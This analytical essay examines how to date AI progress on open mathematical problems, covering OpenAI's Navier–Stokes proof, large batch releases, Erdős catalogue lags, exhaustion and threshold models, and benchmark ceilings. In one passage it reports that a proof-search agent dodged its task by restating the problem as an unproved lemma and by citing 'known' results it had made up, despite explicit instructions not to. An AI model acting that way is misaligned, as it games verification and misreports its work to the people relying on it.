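The September result on the equations of fluid flow is the clearest case, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full timeline. The company began training a new model on 28 August, six days before it launched Astra. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones. The agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. Astra then spent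 17 hours formalizing and checking the proof in Lean, and OpenAI published it on 8 September.

A historic proof became public five days after Astra's launch on 3 September, but a different model had found it, so an outsider who relied on the dates would probably have credited the wrong model. The model that found the proof was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and OpenAI still hadn't released it a month later. Its training wasn't complete, and staff moved the agents to a further trained version when one became available, so the work was not done by a single fixed model.

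The timing of the rumour also matters. OpenAI's staff also mention the new model's jump in performance as a reason for the attempt, but it was the rumour that reached them on 1 September. If it had come two weeks later, the proof might have come two weeks later too, with no difference in what the model could do.

Dating the work behind the rumour by its publication would lead to the opposite error. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had their breakthrough on 15 August and published hastily in September after learning that OpenAI had its own result. They published just after Astra's launch, but the breakthrough came 19 days before it, with the help of a model that was already public.

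### The release of 6 October

OpenAI's October release is the largest batch in the record, with 722 papers on 372 problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) also reports. About 9% of them led to papers that OpenAI chose to publish. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it was given. It solved special cases of another 27% and made other kinds of partial progress on the rest.

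Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. The two sources may have counted different things, since there are almost twice as many papers as problems, or counted at different times, since OpenAI promised to add formalizations as it obtained them. By either count, most of the results lacked a complete computer check when they came out.

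Even for the results with a Lean proof, nobody had confirmed four days after the release that the formal statements matched the original problems. This matters more for some results than for others. The formal claim about the zeros of the zeta function leaves little room for a mismatch, because it is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard library. The three withdrawals and fourteen repairs in the first few days are not alarming in themselves, since three out of 372 is less than 1%, and Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research at this level. But these counts leave out any errors that take longer than a few days to find.

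The cost per result was low. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive plan for individuals. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to 1 million to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and $100 to $1,000. At that rate, all 372 results would have cost about $37,000 to $372,000, not counting failed attempts. The group of agents that resolved the fluid-flow problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, thousands of times as many as an average October result. OpenAI says one October result, the theorem on the zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more computing power.

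In a timeline, one publication date stands for weeks of work. The model had been in training for 39 days by 6 October, and OpenAI had reported more than 100 solved problems by 21 September. Even if the model had produced the 372 results at a steady pace over those 39 days, or between nine and ten a day, the public record would still show nothing for weeks and then 372 results in one evening.

The files contain a few clues about the order. The paper on the zeta function has the date 30 September in its name, and the one on equations with solutions in fractions has 6 October, but these may be the dates of the manuscripts rather than of the discoveries. One supporting paper is dated 7 October, the day after the release.

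OpenAI released another batch of results on 26 October, three in all, in analysis, computer science and physics. The company had asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results, and those experts advised a different release strategy for each, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, gives the dates for the result in analysis, a proof of a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had formalised it in Lean the next day. OpenAI spent the remaining week on consultation, so the three results share a date because of how the company released them.

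### When the catalogue lags behind

The Erdős database adds a further delay between solving a problem and recording it as resolved. Between 1 and 9 September, its editors marked about 1.4 problems a day as resolved. Over the next 38 days they marked one, or about 0.03 a day, even though OpenAI solved and published some of the hardest problems in those weeks. Treating these dates as solution dates would suggest that the rate of solving fell about fiftyfold after 9 September.

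The count may have lagged behind the papers. Hundreds of long papers had arrived at once, only eleven days before the last saved copy, and somebody had to check the proofs and work out which catalogue entries they settled. Willems notes that the site may list a Lean solution before the editors update a problem's status, so even a checked proof may not appear in the count immediately.

The delay varies, and it is likely to be longest when the most results arrive, because the editors then have the most to read. A constant delay of three weeks would move every peak three weeks later without changing its shape, but a varying delay can make a real burst look like a pause. An apparent burst then follows when the editors catch up, possibly in a month when nobody solves anything. Anyone who wants to credit the next large jump in the Erdős series to a newer model should therefore check it against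 the October papers first.

### Rival laboratories on the same day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Something similar had happened in October with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted another. An internal version of Claude had found the central algorithm in Anthropic's refutation on 16 October.

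One reading is that the two companies' models reached about the same level of ability at about the same time. If so, the coincidence is evidence about capability, since a problem that went unsolved for almost fifty years is unlikely to be solved twice in a day by luck.

But perhaps only the publications coincided. A company that already has a proof has good reason to release it as soon as a rival does, to share the credit. A company without a proof may hear that one exists and put its agents to work on the problem, because knowing that a problem is solvable helps it choose among hundreds. OpenAI has described doing both with the fluid-flow equations. The rumour prompted its attempt, and once it had a checked proof, it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a simultaneous release.

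Two announcements like these count as closer to one event than to two. They also make a burst look broader than it was. If three laboratories each hold a few finished results and one publishes, the others may publish theirs within the week, and the whole field will seem to have advanced at once.

### Tao's criticisms of the public evidence

In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao described four weaknesses in the public evidence about AI mathematics and observed that most of this evidence had not been gathered under controlled conditions. He was discussing how to measure what the systems can do, but the same weaknesses affect what we can learn from release and announcement dates.

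Developers seldom report their failures. When OpenAI published the ten advances in August, it did not reveal how many other problems it had tried without success. The date would be good evidence of a new ability if earlier models had failed at all ten problems, but if Astra was the first model to attempt them, it would mainly show when somebody first tried. The October release was better because OpenAI gave the total number of problems, about 4,000. The mathematician Henry Wilton, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), still objected that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or disclosed its failure rates. A total is enough to calculate an overall success rate, but we would need to know which problems failed to tell whether the successes were just the easy ones. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, about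 five times as high. We cannot compare the two rates without both lists of problems.

Costs are often missing from announcements too. OpenAI has been fairly open about the costs of its successes. It estimated that finding the ten August solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, and its executives put the cost of the fluid-flow effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Without such figures, a thousandfold increase in a company's monthly spending would look like an improvement in its models.

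Tao's third concern is that mathematicians may have helped more than the announcements suggest. On the fluid-flow problem, OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents, moved agents to the problem that looked most promising, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American report in which OpenAI said that almost all the October results came from one agent and one prompt. The two releases were four weeks apart and came from the same line of internal models, but the first depended much more on staff attention, so a burst like it may end because the staff stop working on it.

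The fourth weakness is contamination, meaning that some or all of a solution was already in the literature and so in the model's training data. Tao treats this as a matter of degree, ranging from repeating a published proof, as many of the October 2025 "solutions" did, to combining known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do. Contamination can make a burst of results retrieved from the literature look like a burst of new proofs.

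The September dispute raised the possibility that Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work had influenced OpenAI's proof. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped to improve its models. It also points out that the proofs differ a great deal. But if there was any such influence, the two results were not fully independent, and their closeness in time would be weaker evidence that AI mathematics in general had sped up.

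Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth weakness, which is the most serious one for dating progress. Developers don't test successive models on the same problems under the same conditions, so we don't know when models first became able to prove these results. Anecdotes provide some evidence. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to the *Proofs and Prompts* collection, had often tried to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F with ChatGPT before OpenAI's October release answered it. That suggests the earlier models couldn't do it, but as Wu acknowledged, he may not have had the newest model or used enough tokens.

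Controlled tests can give better evidence of when an ability appeared than release and announcement dates do. If Astra fails at a problem several times in August and its successor solves it in October with the same budget, the ability probably appeared between those two models. Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 problems allow this kind of comparison.

### Which dates would help

We would learn much more from four dates than from the launch and the announcement: when a version of the model became available inside the company, when staff first used it on research mathematics, when someone first gave it the problem, and when it found the proof. The date of the particular version is a better starting point than the end of training, because in the September case a model achieved a historic result before its training ended.

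OpenAI's three large announcements between August and early October give very different amounts of this information. Blank cells mark dates the announcements leave out.

| Result | Training began | First attempt | Proof found | Published | Model's public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten advances | | | | 1 August | 3 September |
| Fluid flow with an outside force | 28 August | 1 September | 5 September | 8 September | Not by 6 October |
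| 372 problems | 28 August | | More than 100 by 21 September | 6 October | Not by 6 October |

For the fluid-flow problem, only eleven days passed between the start of training and publication, a delay that hardly matters in a monthly count. We can't put an upper limit on the delay for the ten advances, because an early version of Astra might have found some of the proofs in July or well before.

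With the missing dates, researchers could distinguish between explanations for the bursts that they can't tell apart from publication dates alone. If new models cause the bursts, solutions should cluster soon after each model's first internal use and then become less frequent. If effort causes them, solutions should follow the first attempts, regardless of the model's age. If the proofs are spread evenly over time but published in bunches, the bursts come from the way companies release results. OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably get most of these dates, including those of failed attempts, from their own logs.

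## How a model uses up the problems within its reach

A burst can end even if the model hasn't changed. People run a new model on a list of open problems, and it solves some. Those come off the list, so the next run covers only problems the model has already failed on, which tend to be harder for it. It solves fewer of these, and fewer still on the run after that. New solutions then stay rare until someone changes the model, the tools around it or the list.

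### Why each pass finds less

Suppose a model has the same probability p of solving a given problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this probability across all the problems on the list gives the expected number solved after n attempts at each.

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 problems, a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of 10, a 5% chance for each of 40 others, and no chance of solving the remaining 950.

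| Pass | New solutions among the 10 | New solutions among the 40 | All new solutions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 26.0 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 46.9 |

The model is as good on the tenth pass as on the first, yet it finds less than a fifth as many new solutions. By the end of the fifth pass it has solved nearly all of the ten easy problems, but about 24 of the 40 harder ones are still unsolved after ten passes. So a pause can begin well before the model has solved everything it could.

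Hard problems are also difficult to tell from impossible ones. A problem that a model has a 5% chance of solving per attempt will remain unsolved after ten attempts 60% of the time. The chance of failing every time drops below 5% only after 59 attempts, and hardly anyone tries an open problem that many times.

Real attempts aren't always independent. *Eureka* (2026) describes a service that searches for Lean proofs and saves its unfinished work. On a set of benchmarks, its first recorded run proved 83.4% of the entries, and restarting from the saved work raised this to 94.2%. The number of olympiad problems proved rose from 5 to 22 out of 24. Fresh starts would presumably have gained less, so the formula can underestimate the gains from later passes when a system builds on its earlier ones.

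The probability also depends on the whole setup, so a problem that is nearly hopeless for one system can be within reach of another. *h1* (2026) reports 16 attempts at each of six Erdős problem statements that a Google DeepMind agent had already solved. On Problem 125, every attempt ran into Lean's time limits.

### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) illustrates exhaustion with a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and quick, but short. Both authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do.

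The apples hang at heights from 0 to 1. The person can reach all of them, and the robot can reach only those below a height λ, which is less than 1. For each dollar spent, the person finds unpicked apples at a constant rate h, and the robot finds the ones within its reach at a constant rate a. Finding one apple makes no difference to the chance of finding another. If the apples are evenly spread, then after spending H on the person and A on the robot, the share of apples still on the tree is

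λ·e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)·e^(−hH)

The part before the plus sign covers the low apples, which both the robot and the person can pick, and the rest covers the high apples, which only the person can pick. For an uneven tree, λ becomes the share of apples that hang below the robot's height.

With no human effort (H = 0), the share of problems remaining falls quickly at first but never drops below 1 − λ (the wall), however much money goes to the robot. A person working alone starts more slowly but eventually overtakes the robot.

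Someone with a fixed budget should therefore pay for the robot first and switch to the person once a dollar buys more apples that way. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives the robot spending at which to switch:

A* = (1/a)·ln[λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h)]

This holds if λa is greater than h; otherwise the robot is never worth using. Suppose the robot can reach a tenth of the tree's apples and finds them 100 times as fast as the person for the same money. The expression in square brackets is then 0.1 × 99 / 0.9 = 11, so the robot should stop when only one in eleven of the low apples it started with is left. By then it has picked 91% of the apples it could reach, which is about 9% of all the apples on a tree that nobody had picked before.

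A more capable model brings new problems within reach, and the process starts again. Cunningham and Shetty therefore predict a one-time jump for each model generation, followed by rapidly diminishing returns. They contrast this with the usual models of AI-assisted research, in which a better AI permanently speeds up progress. By their loose estimate, an agent of March 2026 could advance a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a week of professional work (a month, in another passage) before it stalled, and running it twice would not double the gain.

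They also have a version in which the robot grows. In AI research the apples are improvements to AI itself, so the height of the next generation depends on the harvest so far:

next λ = β·max(0, apples harvested − a minimum)

Here β is how much height each additional apple adds. With human effort held fixed, growth sustains itself if β times the density of apples around the robot's current height exceeds 1. This feedback matters less in mathematics, because solving a conjecture about prime numbers does not generally make the next model stronger. But in mathematics too, if each generation clears everything below its height, the next gains only the apples between the old height and the new one that people haven't already picked. A much stronger model could then produce a small burst if few problems remain in that band.

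Cunningham and Shetty do not expect clean steps in the overall record. New models and harnesses arrive in quick succession, human discoveries give agents more to do, and people use AI to speed up their own work. Major launches came about once a month in 2026, so one generation's jump could easily have overlapped with the next.

### Whether it fits proofs

The evidence in *An Apple-Picking Model* comes mostly from attempts to make software and AI training faster. In one example, Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days trying about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to reach a target by around 11%.

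In some ways open problems fit the picture better than algorithms do, because each problem is separate and normally stays solved. Cunningham and Shetty quote Tao as saying that AI tools "either succeed or they fail" and are poor at leaving partial progress for others to build on. It is also plausible that humans solve problems at a constant rate, since Hisano and Sornette could not reject a steady rate of 1% a year for famous conjectures.

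The sharp cut-off at λ fits less well. Models solve many problems only occasionally, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's repeated attempts, so the limit is gradual. The tree also has a fixed number of apples, all of which people can reach, whereas mathematicians keep posing new problems, and nobody knows whether people can solve them all.

A more serious difficulty is that the problems that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for machines. Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as a problem that is easy for the agent. This is reasonable, but it means we can't tell how high a problem is from its age or fame, and have to let the agent try it.

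### Three measurements on the Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such sweep, in which Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia worked on 700 Erdős problems between 2 and 9 December 2025. Aletheia's built-in verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary prose, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct. Of the 63, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not intended, because of a flaw in the wording or a misread definition, and the other 13 correctly answered the intended question.

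The ratio of 13 to 700, 1.9%, is not a success rate. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia located five of those solutions and rediscovered the other three. Three of the five new results settled only one part of a multi-part problem. Only the solutions to Problems 652 and 1051 were both new and complete, and the solution to 652 follows immediately from published results.

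The 700 is a poor denominator too, because it includes problems that had been solved long before or that the catalogue had misstated. The verifier may also have rejected some correct answers. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues including Tao, warns more generally against placing benchmark accuracy and solutions to open problems on one scale of ability.

Even the five new results are provisional. Feng and colleagues had counted nine before they finished searching the literature, and Quanta Magazine later put the number at four. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had found the remaining results too but never considered them worth publishing. They judge that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that the problems had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty".

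Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used Lean to do most of the checking. Their Google DeepMind agent, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine of the 353 Erdős statements it tried from a public Lean collection, or 2.5%. It gave up on a statement after 3,000 episodes, each a series of exchanges between a language model and the Lean compiler. The 2.5% figure comes closer to a real success rate, because every statement had the same stopping rule and experts confirmed that the nine matched the original questions. However, the 353 are not a random sample of the catalogue, and problems that are easy to write in Lean may also be easier to solve there.

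Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran a much simpler agent 100 times on each of the nine solved statements. By grouping the runs, they estimated how often at least one attempt in a group of one, three, six or ten would succeed. Larger groups succeeded more often, but the gains shrank as the groups grew, as the formula predicts. The simple agent eventually solved all nine, while versions of it that used smaller models solved none. The comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, so we can't tell whether 100 attempts by the simple agent would have solved any of the other 344.

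In a sample of the failures, the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Explicit instructions not to do this didn't help. In other cases it relied on "known" results that it had made up. These failures don't look like near misses, and repeating the same run seems unlikely to fix either fault.

The third measurement comes from a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both failed and successful attempts. Tao (2026) wrote on 17 January that, going by its entries, the true success rate on Erdős problems was about "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, even that rate would yield roughly six to twelve solutions. Tao added that the successes were overwhelmingly on problems at the easy end.

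This is the loosest of the three figures. According to the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, most of the attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro, and "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Reviewers can then label an attempt incorrect, trivial, already known or accepted, among other things. Anyone can contribute attempts, so the problems didn't all get the same effort.

### Running another system on the same list

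A success rate of 1% or 2% does not show that the other problems were out of reach. Running a different system on the same list is a better test, and a small amount of evidence of this kind shows that AI systems that winter could solve problems Aletheia had not solved in December. Feng and colleagues list six Erdős problems (205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729) that other AI users had fully solved by the end of January and that are not among Aletheia's 13. At least five of the solutions came from GPT-5.2 Pro, including one for Problem 281 that later turned out to have a precedent in the literature, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao found the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones.

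A much larger test, outside the Erdős catalogue, comes from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where mathematicians also record conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 492 of these conjectures and resolved 44, or 9%. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave newer models the same 492 statements, a simple set of tools and up to $50 per conjecture.

| System | Conjectures resolved |
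|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro and resolved more than three times as many conjectures. Higher spending per solution doesn't explain the gap, since the newer models averaged $6 to $10 per solution and the DeepMind team put its own average at roughly $10.

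Conjectures mistranslated into Lean might explain some of the gap. People had checked that the Lean statements were faithful for all 44 Nexus solutions, but nobody did the same for Claude's 147. A mistranslated conjecture is usually easier to settle. However, it would take about a hundred such errors to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely in a set that deals mostly with whole numbers and simple operations. The agent design changed along with the model. Adamczewski found no benefit from a more elaborate agent or from access to the mathematics literature, which suggests that the model mattered more, but he did not run the old model in the new setup.

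The next generation, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained much less. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, these models resolved 43% to 44%, a few points more than the models before them. So the gain from a new generation on a list of problems can be large or very small.

The share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, and it was still rising at $200. The formula gives a curve like this when the probabilities are spread over a very wide range, say from one in two down to one in ten thousand, instead of falling into a few groups. Each tenfold increase in effort then brings another set of problems within reach, so the models keep finding solutions, but these become steadily more expensive.

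The OEIS conjectures are a favourable case because DeepMind asked Gemini to choose ones that looked suitable for automated proof and were not famous. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and most had probably received little attention.

### Epoch AI's ceiling of October 2025

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated the limit of what the models of that time could solve. FrontierMath is an earlier benchmark of very difficult problems whose answers are known but private. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on each of 290 problems and counted those it solved at least once.

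| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling added less than the one before, and extending the pattern gave a ceiling below 50%. As a check, Epoch AI had GPT-5 try ten randomly chosen unsolved problems another 100 times each, and it solved none of them.

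A model that has failed a problem 132 times could still have a success rate of about 2% on it. Epoch AI gives the example of a proof that needs ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand, so the model would need around 709 attempts for an even chance of success. Epoch AI would still count that problem as within reach, but under the definition used here, that depends on how much 709 attempts cost.

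Pooling all of Epoch AI's runs, across every model, raised the share of problems solved to 57%, or 165 problems. Epoch AI guessed that repeating all the runs indefinitely would solve less than 70%. The models had largely the same limits. When Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups, 140 of the 165 problems had a solution in at least two of them. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run did, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system that could search the web. If models overlap this much, then once one company's model has solved all the problems it can on a list, a rival's model of the same generation may solve few more.

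The ceiling applied to the models of October 2025 and is now out of date. At the time, Epoch AI projected a score of 70% on the benchmark for the first half of 2026. Its later tests use open problems, and the best scores were 44% on the OEIS subset and 3% on Bloom's 68 hard Erdős problems. These scores can't be compared with the ceiling because the problems are of a different kind. But AI had solved hardly any open problems by autumn 2025, so a ceiling measured then was of little use for predicting the following year's results.

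### New entries and untouched lists

If the pauses in the Erdős series occur because models run out of problems they can solve, adding new problems should delay that point. Nobody has run a model on a problem when it is first added, so some of the new problems should be easy.

The catalogue grew quickly at first, then more slowly. Of the 229 entries it gained between September 2025 and mid-October 2026, 187 had been added by the end of January, when Feng and colleagues wrote up their sweep. The number of unsolved problems had risen to 696 by then, and it fell over the following months. The supply of new problems therefore shrank at about the same time as the monthly counts. This fits the exhaustion account, but the pattern would be much the same if people had lost interest in both adding problems and solving them.

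When Bloom started the site, he hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". He would therefore not regard it as a failure if a model ran out of problems it could solve.

A model that has solved all the Erdős problems it can may still be able to solve many problems elsewhere. Most of Erdős's questions belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved easier for language models than other fields. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes were concentrated in a few areas where Lean's library is mature. A system that must write its proofs in Lean can therefore run out of suitable problems while whole fields remain almost untouched.

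The volunteers who ran their agents on Left to Solve in late November 2026 are the best example. If they did solve 2,400 problems in 48 hours, that was nearly 5% of the list, around twice the share of Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. They didn't need to wait for a new model. A forecaster who had concluded from the quiet weeks in the Erdős series that AI was running out of solvable problems would have been badly wrong.

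### The long tail of neglected problems

In an interview with Wong in *The Edge of Mathematics*, Tao divided the Erdős problems into a small core of high-profile ones and a "long tail of very obscure problems". He said AI had been very good at working through this tail and solving the easiest problems in it.

The evidence from the winter supports him. Aletheia's results were minor, and Scientific American reported that AI had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, mostly by finding old papers. On this view, a problem could be open simply because no expert had spent an afternoon on it. The supply of such problems is large but limited, and once it runs out, progress should slow sharply until models can solve harder ones.

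Tao thought they were a long way from that. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, published in the spring, he compared AI systems to jumping robots that can clear a six-foot wall but are "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". He did imagine the robots eventually clearing ten feet or even a hundred. Igor Pak, also of UCLA, expected certain great problems to stay open for centuries and doubted that AI could make "any dents" in them.

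Problem 1196 was an early sign that AI's successes were not limited to neglected problems. It concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Physics World, mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years when Liam Price, the amateur who had helped to solve Problem 728, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and the model solved it. Nature reports that earlier attempts had begun by restating the problem in terms of probability, while the model worked with it in its original form. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto considered the result "reasonably interesting", unlike AI's previous Erdős solutions.

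This problem was hard for people but easy for the machine. If everyone who tries a problem starts the same way, and that way doesn't work, then decades of failure are weak evidence of how hard the problem is for a solver that starts differently. Many problems that mathematicians consider difficult may be like this, and ranking them by human difficulty would overstate how hard they are for a machine.

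Tao's long tail was a good description of what AI had solved by January 2026, but by May it was no longer a good guide to what AI would solve next. AI had solved a quarter of Bloom's 68 hard problems by the end of October, and in November it solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

The high success rate on the 68 problems at the top may partly reflect where the effort went, because well-funded companies had given them a great deal of attention and had not done the same for most of the tail. The rate therefore doesn't show that difficulty has stopped mattering. The Left to Solve results show that some problems in the tail were solved too.

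In January the question had been whether the models would run out of problems they could solve. By September Tao was worried about the supply of problems for mathematicians as well. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that good, fruitful open problems were "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and might become scarce.

Computers can help refill the lists. One of the conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus proved was generated in 1996 by a program called Graffiti. But it is easy to produce many conjectures and much harder to produce good ones. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests only whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find them. A stronger model would end a pause caused by a shortage of good questions only if it was also better at producing them.

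## How a stronger model can open many problems at once

When a model has solved nearly everything it can on a list, a stronger model can start a new burst. In the simplest explanation, each problem has a difficulty, each model has an ability, and a model solves the problems whose difficulty is below its ability. Developers train and release models one at a time, so the best available ability rises in steps, and each step brings a batch of problems within reach at once.

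Suppose a list has 1,000 problems whose difficulty follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A model's ability is measured on the same scale, in standard deviations above or below the average problem. A model at −2.5 can solve only the easiest 0.6% of the list. Each later generation is 0.25 standard deviations stronger than the last.

| Generation | Ability | Problems within reach | Newly within reach |
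|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.50 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | −2.25 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | −2.00 | 23 | 11 |
| 4 | −1.75 | 40 | 17 |
| 5 | −1.50 | 67 | 27 |

Each model improves on the last by the same amount, but the bursts of solutions grow because more problems lie towards the middle of a bell curve of difficulty than at its easy end. If people try each model on the whole list as soon as it arrives, no new solutions appear until the next release. Someone who saw only the solutions might think that progress kept stopping and then jumping further each time.

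Smaller and more frequent steps would remove the pauses. If the developer split the last step into three equal monthly updates, people would find 8, 9 and 10 new solutions in successive months, instead of 27 in one month and none in the next two.

The bursts would stop growing once the models could solve about half the list. The steps just before and just after that point would each bring 99 more problems within reach, and later steps would bring fewer. If the average problem on the list were one standard deviation harder, the same five models would have only 0, 1, 1, 3 and 6 problems within reach, so models can be solving many problems on one list while solving almost none on another.

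### When difficulty comes in clumps

The difficulties of a real list of problems need not follow a bell curve. Tao describes a long tail and a small core of Erdős problems, which suggests at least two clumps of difficulty. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 problems are neglected and have difficulties centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the other 800 have difficulties centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If ability rose from −2.5 to −0.5 in eight equal steps, the successive steps would open 27, 68, 68, 28, 8, 14, 35 and 74 problems.

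The fifth step is as large an improvement as any of the others, but it opens only eight problems. A new model that opens few problems may therefore have improved as much as earlier ones but reached a gap between clumps. The Erdős counts look a little like this, with a smaller peak in September 2026 than in the winter. But nobody has measured how difficult these problems are for AI, and one could fit almost any series after the fact by adjusting the two clumps.

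Software tasks provide a measured example. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated it from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that became able to do the two-minute tasks would soon be able to do most of the half-hour ones. Open problems may also include ranges where difficulty hardly rises, but it would be hard to scale them by human working time because no human has solved them.

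### Whether models find the same problems hard

The threshold account works best if the same problems are hard for every model. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark, provides one test. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, at least one model had solved 13 of its 48 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85%) and 4 of the other 35 (11%).

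With a sharp threshold, GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved all 13 previously solved problems before any new ones. Its two misses are only weak evidence against such a threshold, because the 13 were the pooled successes of many runs, some of them perhaps lucky. Problems that are hard for one model are clearly, to a large extent, hard for others. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but this doesn't seem to explain the new record, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those 28 and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

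Tier 4 scores then rose quickly. The Decoder gives a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, Opus 4.5 scores 150 and Fable 5 scores 162.5. If the difficulty of Tier 4 problems follows a bell curve and Opus 4.5 scored 10%, then one standard deviation of difficulty equals about five index points, and we can calculate what the other models should have scored.

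| Model | Index | Tier 4 score from the threshold model | Reported Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | 66% | about 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 97% | 98% |

The fit is good for such a crude model, but it isn't an independent test, because Tier 4 results probably feed into the index. The scores also come from more than one version of the benchmark. Still, the fit shows how a fairly steady rise of 16 index points in just over nine months could take models from failing nearly all of these problems to solving nearly all of them. Erdős problems vary much more in difficulty, so the same rise in ability should let models solve a smaller share of them.

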